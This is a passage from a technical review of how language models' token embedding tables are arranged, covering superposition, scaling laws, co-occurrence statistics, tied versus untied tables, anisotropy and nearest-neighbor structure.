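The first sum is smallest when every feature's vector has length 1. The second sum is the interference, which is smallest when all the vectors are perpendicular to each other. Elhage and colleagues conclude that such a linear network never benefits from representing more than d features. Training gives the d most important features perpendicular vectors and sets the vectors of the others to zero.

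With the ReLU, each term in the second sum becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)² when feature i is the only active one and has a value of 1. A negative dot product adds nothing to the sum, and a slightly negative bias also removes the contribution of small positive ones.

In the simplest case, two equally important features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, with value x, the readings are x and −x. The ReLU turns them into x and 0, which reconstructs both features perfectly. Errors occur only if both features are active, because they then partly cancel out. If each is active with probability p and the biases are 0, the expected squared error is p²/3. Using the dimension for one feature and always guessing the average value of the other gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is less than 4/7, and at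 p = 1% its error is about 100 times smaller.

The trained networks showed the same effect of sparsity. With five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important ones if all the features were usually active. When each feature was 0 in 80% of inputs, four features fit as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% all five fit as a pentagon. The transitions between such arrangements were abrupt. To measure how much room a feature has, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

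Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension has a value of 1, and one in an opposite pair has 1/2. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at simple fractions such as 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly specific to their network, and they find it very unclear how much applies to real ones. A language model's output step, for instance, uses a softmax instead of a ReLU, so it never removes interference completely. The more general result is that superposition helps only when features are sparse and a nonlinearity filters out the interference.

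### Superposition and the loss of larger models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses almost the same toy network to explain why wider language models make better predictions. In this network, some features occur more often than others. In most experiments, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, and inputs have one active feature on average. Each active feature has a strength between 0 and 2. The smaller networks have 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and the larger ones have 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions.

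Liu and colleagues control the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training technique that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Strong weight decay produces what they call weak superposition, in which the network represents roughly the d most frequent features and ignores the others. The loss is then about 4/3 times the total frequency of the ignored features. This loss follows a power law in the width only if the feature frequencies follow a power law with an exponent α above 1, and the exponent for the loss is then α − 1. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

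Reversing the weight decay, so that it pulls every feature's vector toward length 1, produces strong superposition. The network then represents all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. Since the loss is a squared error, it depends on the squared cosines between the vectors, which average 1/d for random directions in d dimensions. Doubling the width d should therefore halve the loss, largely regardless of the features' frequencies. In the larger networks, the measured exponent α in loss ∝ 1/d^α was 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fall exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline.

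Trained directions differ from random ones in some respects. About d²/2 of the more frequent features had vectors longer than 1, which is close to d(d + 1)/2, the maximum number of vectors that can have equal overlaps. When the frequencies were fairly even, the overlaps between these vectors were more equal in size than those between random vectors. When the frequencies were very uneven, the loss fell faster than 1/d, with an exponent of roughly 2(α − 1).

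To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treat every token as a feature and its row in the output table as the feature's direction. They examined four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No row had a length of zero, so they classify all the models as strongly superposed. The mean squared cosine between rows was roughly proportional to 1/d, although with considerable scatter. They then measured the prediction loss on four text collections and fitted the formula

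L = C / d^a + L₀

The constant L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. Each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection has its own L₀, but all of them share C and a, so the fit has 18 parameters. The fitted exponent a is 0.91 ± 0.04. Liu and colleagues calculated an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla, a series of DeepMind models, from published results.

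### Whether tokens are the basic features

Liu and colleagues call the step from features to tokens a "naive mapping", but some of their evidence favors it over weak superposition. They found that token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. Under weak superposition, the loss would then fall only with the logarithm of the width. With 50,257 tokens, widening a model from 768 to 4,096 dimensions would reduce the width-dependent loss by 40%, whereas a loss proportional to 1/d would fall by 81%. An exponent of 0.91 is much closer to the 1/d prediction.

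But the exponent would be the same if the basic features were properties, word senses or whole phrases. As long as the features far outnumber the dimensions and their directions are spread evenly, the mean squared cosine is close to 1/d, and the exact number of features hardly matters. The two views lead to different predictions only for extremely wide models. If tokens are the basic features, the loss due to limited width should vanish once d reaches V. Liu and colleagues concede that language may contain more independent things than a vocabulary has tokens, in which case the power law would continue beyond that width. Even GPT-3 has four tokens per dimension, so it is too narrow to test which view is right.

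The absence of zero-length rows is also weak evidence, because we would expect nonzero rows under almost any theory of what the vectors contain. A token with a zero-length row would have a logit of 0 in every context, so the model could never learn when to predict it.

The toy network's squared error also differs from the loss of a language model, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token. Liu and colleagues derive a term proportional to the squared cosines for this loss too. They assume that the hidden state has length 1 and points exactly along the correct token's output vector, and that (V − 1)e^(−r) is small, where V is the vocabulary size and r is the length of that vector. For GPT-2's vocabulary, this requires r to be larger than about 11. The model then gives the correct token a probability close to 1, but in real text several continuations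 are often plausible.

Finally, width isn't the only thing that grows in these model families. Liu and colleagues find that the number of parameters rises roughly as d^2.5, partly because wider models also have more layers. An exponent of 0.91 for width therefore corresponds to about 0.36 for the number of parameters, and the same losses could be due to either. They suggest that the losses from limited width and limited depth may shrink at the same rate, or that the loss from limited width may be much larger. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need models that vary in width but not in depth. For now, the results are consistent with superposition as a cause of the scaling law, but they don't show that it is the cause or that tokens are the units.

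### Properties that occur together

Liu and colleagues' toy features occur independently, and the error of √(k/d) assumes unrelated directions. Properties in language often occur together, and related ones may have related directions. Suppose 50 properties that usually occur together all have cosines of 0.1 with one another. Their overlaps then add up instead of canceling. When all 50 are present, each gives a reading of 5.9 instead of about 1. When only 49 are present, the missing one still gives a reading of 4.9. This is a large false alarm, but also a reasonable guess if the missing property nearly always accompanies the others.

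Elhage and colleagues tested features that were always active together and found that training gave them perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, the network placed them side by side, and with even less, it kept only their sum. Features that were never active together ended up with opposite directions, which let the ReLU remove their interference.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can be useful. For example, if two words always occur together, both can be represented by the same vector of length 1/√2. When both are present, each word's reading gets 1/2 from the word itself and 1/2 from its partner, for a total of exactly 1. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 would give the same readings, but they would use two dimensions instead of one and twice the total squared length.

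This also works for larger groups of features. If all the variation in n features lies in d dimensions, a linear network can reconstruct them perfectly with a total squared length of d, whereas filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a total of about n. Weight decay penalizes squared length, so it favors the linear solution. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the features were independent, so they had no variation in common, and weight decay eliminated the rare ones instead.

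To test the idea on real text, Prieto and colleagues trained a network like Elhage and colleagues' on the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the". Each input showed which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

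The vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighboring months occur together more often. A linear readout without a ReLU recovered the months, explaining 98% of the variance (R² = 0.98), even though no month's vector was perpendicular to the others. "December" also raised the reading for "Christmas", but all twelve months together had almost no effect on it.

The clearest case of useful interference is the word "Beatles". When the input contained only that word, the network could hardly reconstruct it (R² near zero), but on real passages the R² was above 0.5. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The network also used a negative bias and the ReLU to suppress false alarms when related words appeared without "Beatles".

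In one network with 800 dimensions, using an R² of 0.5 as the threshold, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words required the ReLU. The remaining 5,405 words, more than half of the vocabulary, were in neither group.

Prieto and colleagues describe these networks as deliberately simple, since they reconstruct lists of words rather than predict the next token. The networks still show that a high cosine between two directions isn't necessarily a failure to separate them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction between incidental interference, which results from a lack of room, and structural interference, in which features share a subspace because they are related. In its example, the features of a hand game share one subspace and those of a coin share another, perpendicular to the first. Treating each feature as an independent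 direction would lose this grouping.

### Properties with more than one dimension

The circle of months also makes it harder to count properties. If twelve vectors are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbors have a cosine of 0.87. We can describe the vectors as twelve overlapping properties, one per month, in two dimensions, or as combinations of two perpendicular properties, the sine and cosine of the month's angle. Only the first description involves superposition, although the vectors are identical. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Joshua Engels and others, 2025), which Prieto and colleagues cite, reports such circles for months and days of the week in real language models.

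Prieto and colleagues separate the two cases by what a model has to compute. They call a feature presence-coding if it indicates whether something is there, and value-coding if it represents a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. To produce value-coding features, they trained a network to give the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is northwest of Denver. Each pair of the 1,000 cities appeared only once, so no cities occurred together more often than others. The city vectors still formed a map, and a linear probe fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

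The network relied mainly on these two coordinates. When the researchers removed everything else from the city vectors, its accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%, but when they removed only the coordinates, it fell to 22%. A network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, produced circles and gave similar results. Co-occurrence therefore can't explain every regular shape. For the months in a language model, both explanations are possible, since neighboring months occur together in text and models also have to answer questions about their order.

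The number of properties in a token vector thus depends on what we count as a property. We should also be careful about inferring stored properties from overlapping directions. We can add any number of directions to a 768-dimensional vector, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a linear readout may then be unable to recover their values accurately. The paper therefore calls for testing overlap and recovery separately. Prieto and colleagues could run both tests for the months because they had chosen the features themselves. With a trained language model, researchers first have to find out what the properties are.

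## How training arranges the vectors

Developers usually fill both tables with small random numbers before training, so the rows start out nearly perpendicular. Any later resemblance between the rows for " cat" and " cats" comes from gradient descent. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes how the loss (the negative log probability of the correct token) would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These gradients differ greatly between the two tables, which explains much of what researchers find in trained models.

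### Every output row moves at every position

Let h be the last hidden state at some position, wᵢ the output row of token i, pᵢ the model's probability for that token, and y the token that really comes next. The logit of token i is wᵢ · h. The derivative of the loss with respect to this logit is p_y − 1 for token y and pᵢ for every other token, and the chain rule multiplies it by h. With a step size of η, gradient descent makes these changes:

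w_y ← w_y + η(1 − p_y)h

wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηpᵢh for every other token i

The correct token's row moves toward the hidden state, and all other rows move away from it in proportion to their probabilities. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, suppose "cat" comes next. With η = 1, the row for "cat" moves by 0.56h and the row for "cats" by −0.54h, while the rows for the two dog tokens hardly move. If "cat" and "cats" each follow this hidden state half the time, the average movements are only 0.06h and −0.04h, and they shrink to zero as the two probabilities approach 50%.

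A trained output row is roughly its random starting value plus a weighted sum of hidden states. Tokens that follow similar contexts have similar hidden states added to their rows, so their rows end up pointing in similar directions.

The same rule makes rare tokens resemble each other even if they have nothing in common. At the start of training, the model gives every token a probability of about 1/V. If a token's share of the text is f, the average movement of its row per position is η times

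f h̄ᵢ − h̄/V

where h̄ᵢ is the average hidden state just before token i and h̄ is the average over all positions. For a common token, f h̄ᵢ is much larger than h̄/V, so the row moves toward the token's own contexts. For a token with f far below 1/V, h̄/V is larger, and it is the same for every token. Unless h̄ happens to be zero, all these rows drift together in the direction of −h̄. Most of the vocabulary is in this position. If frequency were exactly proportional to 1/rank, about 46,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would be rarer than 1/V.

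Biś, Podkorytov and Liu described this common drift in *Too much in common* (2021). The prediction loss doesn't correct it directly, because adding the same vector c to every output row adds c · h to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

With plain gradient descent, the average output row wouldn't move, because the changes to the rows at each position add up to zero. The many rare tokens would drift one way and a few frequent ones would move much further the other way. But developers mostly train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. A rare token's tiny gradients produce steps almost as large as a frequent token's, so the movements no longer cancel and the average row drifts. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk make this argument in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) and propose using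 the same divisor for all tokens.

### An input row moves only when its token occurs

A token's input row affects the loss only through the positions where the token occurs. Its gradient is the sum of the derivatives of the loss with respect to the first hidden state at each of those positions. Those derivatives include the effect on the loss at later positions that use information from the token. If the token isn't in the batch, the gradient is zero, and only weight decay and the optimizer's momentum can change the row.

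If a token makes up one ten-millionth of the training text and each batch has a million tokens, about one batch in ten contains it, so its input row has a nonzero gradient in about one step in ten. But its output row receives a million small gradient contributions in every step. A token that never occurs in the training text keeps an input row with no information about its use.

Lopardo and colleagues measured how far the input and output rows moved from their random starting values in OLMo-1B-0724, which has separate tables and published checkpoints from throughout training. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine between the rows and their starting values was 0.56 for output rows and 0.87 for input rows, or angles of about 56 and 30 degrees. The larger OLMo-7B showed the same pattern after 50,000 steps, with cosines of 0.38 and 0.75. Input rows also move far in the long run. By the end of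 Pythia-1B's training, their cosine with their starting values was only 0.32, compared with 0.21 for output rows.

Token frequency also affects vector lengths. After 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, nearly all of OLMo-1B-0724's input rows still had lengths between about 0.8 and 1.0, whatever the token's frequency. Its output rows were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, and shorter again for tokens more frequent than that. This may be because the most frequent tokens, such as " the" and the comma, follow so many kinds of context that the hidden states summed into their output rows partly cancel out.

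### From co-occurrence to geometry

To see which arrangement these movements lead to, we can look at a language model with no layers, which predicts a token j from a single earlier token i. The logit is wⱼ · eᵢ, where eᵢ is the input row of token i. Training balances the pushes when the model's probabilities match the text. If the vectors have enough dimensions for that,

wⱼ · eᵢ = ln(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)) + ln Pⱼ + cᵢ

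where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two tokens together, Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities, and cᵢ is a constant that the softmax ignores.

The logarithm of Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ) is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares the rate at which two tokens occur together to the rate expected by chance. If "ski" is one word in 100,000 and "December" one in 10,000, chance would produce the pair once in a billion. If the pair occurs five times in a billion, the PMI is ln 5, or about 1.6. The other term, ln Pⱼ, is the token's log frequency. Many models, including GPT-2, have no separate parameter for it at the output, so the vectors have to encode it. The simplest way is for all hidden states to share a component along which the output rows differ according to frequency.

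Word2vec and similar methods learn from co-occurrence alone, which makes them easier to analyze than language models. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the result that such training approximately fits the dot products of the word vectors to a matrix M with the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

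This is close to the PMI for moderate values but always lies between −2 and 2. For "ski" and "December", it is 1.33. M has V rows and columns, but d-dimensional vectors can reproduce only a matrix of rank d. The best approximation keeps the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. Each eigenvector is a pattern of co-occurrence across the whole vocabulary, and a word's coordinate along it is the word's entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's size. In these methods, vectors that are too narrow lose the weakest patterns first, so a pattern that affects thousands of words is kept even in narrow vectors.

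### Why months form a circle

How often two months occur together in Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, have about the same relative frequency as June and August. Karkada's team call this translation symmetry. Under this symmetry, each row of the 12-by-12 block of M for the months is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always sine and cosine waves, whatever the numbers in it are. One pair of waves completes one cycle per year, the next pair two cycles, and so on.

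If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. A month's two largest coordinates are then proportional to cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), where t is the number of the month, so the months lie on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline fits the data well. If the association falls by a factor of e over six months, for example, their formula gives the yearly waves about 3.7 times the squared amplitude of the twice-yearly ones. The faster waves add ripples to the circle only in further dimensions.

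The same reasoning applies to sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years, whose vectors form an open, rippled curve. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that they break the symmetry. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, so a linear probe can approximate the states' coordinates well from a few dimensions.

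The circle of months described in the previous section can form without information about how often neighboring months occur together, which Prieto and colleagues used to explain it. Karkada and colleagues took the statistics for 25,000 words, set all the co-occurrences between months to their chance values, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the result. They left out "May" when looking for the circle because its other meanings distort its vector, and found that the other months still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from other words. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and the reverse is true of "beach". The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work.

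They also prove a simplified version of this. If N words vary with the season, the seasonal eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, but deleting the months' co-occurrences with each other changes only 144 matrix entries, so for large N it hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. This is a good reason to expect similar geometry in models trained on different texts, and to be wary of explaining the cosine of two tokens by how often those two occur together.

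The evidence from language models comes from hidden states, not embedding rows. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and found the predicted circle in the hidden states at the last token. The curve for calendar years can't come from the embedding table alone, because the model's tokenizer splits numbers into digits and the table has no row for 1776. For US states, the strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the others, and the researchers left it out of the comparison with the map. Translation symmetry therefore accounts for shapes that both kinds of model share, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the structure in a large model's embedding table.

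### What tying does to the table

If one matrix serves as both the input and output tables, its gradient is the sum of the gradients from the two uses. Lopardo and colleagues trained OLMo-1B with tied embeddings and recorded the two gradients separately. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output gradient accounted for about 70% of the combined gradient norms.

To find out what kind of table tying produces, researchers compared the embedding table of the published tied OLMo-1B with the input and output tables of the untied OLMo-1B-0724. Coordinates have no common meaning in two separately trained models, and without adjustment the rows for the same token had a cosine of about 0.01. The researchers therefore fitted a linear map from one table to the other before measuring. The tied table was then closer to the untied output table (mean cosine 0.719) than to the untied input table (0.525). With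 only a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, the mean cosines were 0.669 and 0.420.

A second method needs no map. For each token, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbors were the same in both tables:

| Tied model | Untied model | Tied and untied output | Tied and untied input | Untied input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 71% | 37% | 37% |
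| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | 41% | 37% | 61% |

In all three comparisons, the tied table is more like an output table. But none of the pairs differs only in tying. The two OLMo models used different versions of the training data. The Qwen3 models differ in size, and their developers haven't published the data. GPT-Neo and Pythia share their training data but not all of their design. Pythia's input and output tables have more neighbors in common with each other than either has with GPT-Neo's table, so the differences between these two models evidently matter more than the difference between input and output. Each setting is also represented by only one training run. The OLMo and Qwen3 results are still hard to explain without an effect of tying, because the tied table resembles the untied model's output table more than the untied model's own input table does.

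Lopardo and colleagues then tested the cause by training the tied OLMo-1B for 10,000 steps with the input gradients multiplied by five. The tied table's similarity to the untied input table rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. These values are low because training was short. Even two unrelated random tables of this size would reach about 0.17 after the rotation that best aligns them.

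The changes are in the predicted direction but close only about an eighth of the gap. If the output part still made up 70% of the gradient before scaling, the input part would be about twice as large as the output part after scaling, and the table should have ended up closer to an input table. The relative size of the gradients therefore can't fully explain the result. One possibility is that a row's output gradients are more consistent from step to step, so they add up while the input gradients partly cancel.

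How much tying harms performance is even less certain. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear readout to each layer and measured how far its predictions were from the model's final ones. At the input, the gap was 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 for the untied one, and the tied model also had the larger gap in the other two pairs. They acknowledge that later layers may compensate. Scaling the input gradients did not consistently improve scores on eight benchmarks, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, got slightly worse (36.6 instead of 35.7). They cite a direct comparison by Chung and colleagues (2020), who trained multilingual models with and without tying. Separate tables raised the average benchmark score from 62.3 to 62.7, but also added 92 million parameters during pretraining.

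### One shared direction in GPT-2

Luisto measured the cosine between every pair of different rows in GPT-2 small's embedding table. The cosines have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.054, whereas those between random vectors would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.036. The rows are therefore unevenly spread across directions, which researchers call anisotropy.

The mean squared cosine is the squared mean of the cosines plus their squared standard deviation, or 0.0756. Its inverse, the effective dimension, is only about 13, compared with a width of 768.

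Nearly all of the mean squared cosine comes from a single direction. If we scale every row to length 1 and average them, the squared length of the average is the mean of all the cosines, 0.27. The average therefore has a length of 0.52, whereas for random rows it would be almost zero. Its direction accounts for at least 27% of the rows' mean squared length, compared with 0.13% if all directions contributed equally. This means the second-moment matrix of the scaled rows has an eigenvalue of at least 0.27. The mean squared cosine, 0.0756, is the sum of the squares of this matrix's eigenvalues, and the square of 0.27 is 96% of that sum.

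To estimate what remains without this direction, we can use a formula from Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, a paper about models that generate text by gradually removing noise from vectors. If every unit vector has the same component √ρ along a common direction, the cosine of tokens i and j is

aᵢⱼ = ρ + (1 − ρ)rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the cosine of the parts perpendicular to that direction. Setting ρ to the mean cosine makes the average of rᵢⱼ zero. In the table below, the last column uses this approximation, and the means and standard deviations come from Luisto for GPT-2 and from Jia and colleagues for the newer models.

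| Input table | Width | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Effective dimension | Without shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.270 | 0.054 | 13 | 180 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 0.309 | 0.047 | 10 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 4,096 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 700 | 1,400 |

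Removing the shared direction makes GPT-2 small's effective dimension about 14 times as large, but still only a quarter of the embedding width. The remaining variation is therefore also uneven across directions, as we would expect if related tokens share properties.

These figures don't fit well with the finding by Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, that the mean squared cosine between output rows is roughly proportional to 1/d in four model families, including GPT-2. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so its output rows are the rows Luisto measured. From the small to the medium model, 1/d falls by a quarter, but the mean squared cosine rises from 0.076 to 0.098 by Luisto's figures. The small model's value is also 58 times 1/d, where d is 768. Luisto's figures therefore don't support applying the 1/d rule to GPT-2's unmodified rows.

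### Mostly perpendicular, with a few close neighbors

Jia and colleagues compared a random sample of 4,096 tokens from each of eight recent models with the rest of that model's vocabulary, leaving out special tokens. Depending on the model, the mean cosine was between 0.016 and 0.030, and between 94.8% and 99.9% of pairs had a cosine within 0.1 of zero.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between a token's vector and its nearest neighbor averages 0.34, compared with about 0.07 for the same number of random vectors of the same width. On average, fewer than two tokens have a cosine above 0.3 with a given token. In Moonlight-16B-A3B, the nearest neighbor's cosine averages 0.49, and about 12 tokens are above 0.3.

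To test how well such a table keeps its tokens apart, Jia and colleagues added random noise to the token vectors of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B and looked for the token with the highest cosine to the result. They still found the original token half the time when the noise was 14.2 times as long as the token's vector. The calculated limit for perfectly perpendicular vectors is 14.4, so the overlaps between the model's vectors barely reduce its tolerance for noise. The tolerance is so high because random noise typically has only 1/64 of its length along any one token's direction. Errors inside a model aren't random in this way, however, and much shorter noise in the direction from " cat" to " cats" could turn the first token into the second.

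### Two classes of model

GPT-2 differs from the newer models in age, size and tying, so we can't tell from the table above which of these matters. Guha compared dozens of open models using one number, ε, equal to the mean cosine plus two standard deviations. The models fell into two classes, one with ε above 0.2 and the other with ε below 0.1. For the two models that Jia and colleagues also measured, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the two papers' values agree to within 0.0002.

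Nearly all of Guha's models with a high ε have tied embeddings. The gradients would lead us to expect this, because rare tokens drift together in the output table, and a tied model uses the same table for its input embeddings. Age doesn't explain the high values, since Qwen3 0.6B, from 2025, has an ε of 0.25. Width doesn't explain them either, at least in the Qwen3 family. The 4B model, which is tied, has a width of 2,560 and an ε of 0.21, while the 30B mixture-of-experts model, which is untied, has a width of only 2,048 and an ε of 0.06.

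Tying doesn't always have this effect. Gemma 3 12B and 27B are tied but have an ε below 0.09, and Guha found some untied models with a high ε. Among Luisto's models, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large are both tied, but their mean cosines are 0.02 and 0.32. Nobody has explained these exceptions. The extreme case is Gemma 7B, whose ε is 0.999, so a large share of its rows must be almost parallel.

Guha goes on to use ε as the overlap that a model tolerates, and estimates how many directions would fit at that tolerance. The estimate comes from computer searches for well-separated vectors, with up to 32,000 vectors and 4,096 dimensions. A simple formula fits the results well:

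k = d · e^(dε²/1.293)

Guha mostly uses a version of the formula with four fitted constants, which gives Llama 2 7B (ε = 0.0645) a capacity of 40 million directions, while the simple formula gives 2.2 billion. Both fit the search results closely (R² above 0.998), so the more than fiftyfold difference reflects the uncertainty of extrapolating beyond 32,000 vectors. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable.

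A more basic problem is that many pairs would exceed the threshold, which Guha calls a heuristic for separating unrelated tokens from related ones. In a bell curve, about 2.3% of values are more than two standard deviations above the mean. For Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, that would put about 12 million pairs above the threshold, so the table doesn't fit within ε. This undermines Guha's conclusion that training packs vectors far better than chance does. On the measures reported for Llama 3.1 8B, trained rows overlap more than random ones, both on average and between nearest neighbors.

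For a table of random vectors, ε would be 2/√d, and the simple formula would give about 22 directions per dimension at any width. Any increase in overlap during training raises ε, which also raises the estimated capacity. Guha notes that ε tends to be lower in wider models and suggests that these models may trade capacity for stability. But the cosines of random vectors also shrink with width, so we would expect some decline even without a trade-off. The two classes are a useful finding about embedding tables, but the capacity estimates are weak evidence of how many properties a model stores.

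### The shape of the whole set

Robinson, Dey and Chiang, in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), tested whether the tokens as a group lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat from close up. Around a point on such a surface, the number of tokens within a distance r should grow like a power of r whose exponent is the surface's dimension. Their null hypothesis was looser, allowing one dimension at short distances and another at long ones, but they still rejected it at many tokens in several open models. They expect a model's responses to be less stable when a prompt contains such a token.

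This limits what we can conclude from the circle of months. A few related tokens may form a smooth shape, but we have no reason to assume that a token located between two related ones always has a meaning between theirs, or that the average of two rows is a meaningful input.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Lee, Weber and colleagues found that the angles between the vectors for the same tokens are often similar in different models, as are the tokens' immediate neighborhoods. They also estimated the dimension of the region around each token, and found that tokens with low values often belonged to clusters with a clear common meaning. They describe the embeddings as lying on a lower-dimensional manifold. This may be compatible with the findings of Robinson, Dey and Chiang, despite the apparent contradiction, because a set can have few dimensions in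 most places and still be irregular at particular points.

The comparison of the OLMo models supports the idea of a shared geometry. The tied table and the untied output table had a cosine of 0.01 before rotation and 0.67 after it, so much of the arrangement was the same though the coordinates differed. A shared arrangement is plausible if co-occurrence determines the geometry. The coordinates can still differ because the loss depends on dot products between rows and hidden states, which stay the same when both are rotated together.

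Lee, Weber and colleagues applied the similarity to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. They transferred steering vectors from one model to another using a linear transformation between the two models' embedding spaces, even when the models had different widths.

### Whether anisotropy does any harm

In 2019, Gao and colleagues argued that the crowding of token vectors into a narrow range of directions limits what a language model can express. They called this crowding the "representation degeneration problem". Lopardo and colleagues cite that paper and six others as evidence that more uniform representations improve performance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report that their change to Adam improves both the embeddings and the model's results if the training set is large enough. This evidence is relatively direct, although the change affects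 how fast the model learns the vectors of rare tokens as well as the shared direction.

A component that is identical in all output rows has no effect on the probabilities. Biś and colleagues found that a simple transformation restores a more even distribution, so the differences between tokens remain. For the input table, Jia and colleagues show that a shared component multiplies the amount of random noise the table tolerates by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the mean cosine. GPT-2's mean cosine of 0.27 gives a factor of 0.85, a loss of 15%. An effective dimension of 13 is a fair description of the raw cosines, but it implies a far larger loss than this and is a poor measure of how well the model can tell tokens apart.

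Rudman and Eickhoff, however, got better results on most of their tasks when hidden states were less evenly distributed. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2024), they added a term to the loss that makes hidden states more or less evenly distributed during fine-tuning. Their experiments concern hidden states, as do several of the papers in favor of even distributions, and an uneven distribution of hidden states may have other causes and effects than a shared direction in the token table. A fair test of the table itself would remove only the shared component during training and leave the learning rates of rare and frequent tokens unchanged.

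## What a token's vector contains

Researchers mainly use two methods to find out which properties the rows of an embedding table share. They list a token's nearest neighbors, or they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a token from its row alone, and test it on tokens left out of training. As a baseline, they run the same probe on random vectors. If the probe does better on the real rows, the table contains information about that property, though the model may not use it.

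### The same word in different forms

A vocabulary usually has several tokens for one common word, such as "run", " run", "Run" and ".run". *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) looked up the five nearest neighbors of 20 words in the input tables of six models, from SmolLM2 (135 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). Shravan first subtracted each table's average row to remove the shared direction. In DeepSeek-V3, all five neighbors of "run" were the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation.

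Across all the words and models, 46% of the neighbors were such typographic variants, compared with almost none in random tables. The share ranged from 35% in DeepSeek-V3 to 55% in Gemma 3 1B. For test words made up of several tokens, such as "magnetized", Shravan averaged the tokens' rows, so words that share a token look similar for that reason alone. Without the two groups of words most affected, the share was 68%.

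Shravan concludes that trained tables group tokens by typography and not by word family, because "runs" and "running" were not among the five nearest neighbors of "run". But the typographic variants of a common word can fill all five places, so "runs" could still be sixth. Shravan also trained a GPT-2-sized model and looked at the ten nearest neighbors of 48 words. In that model, 28% of the neighbors were on a handmade list of about a dozen relatives of the word, and only about 10% were typographic variants. It was trained on 2.5 billion tokens, while the other six models were trained on at least 2 trillion, so the variants may move closer together with more training.

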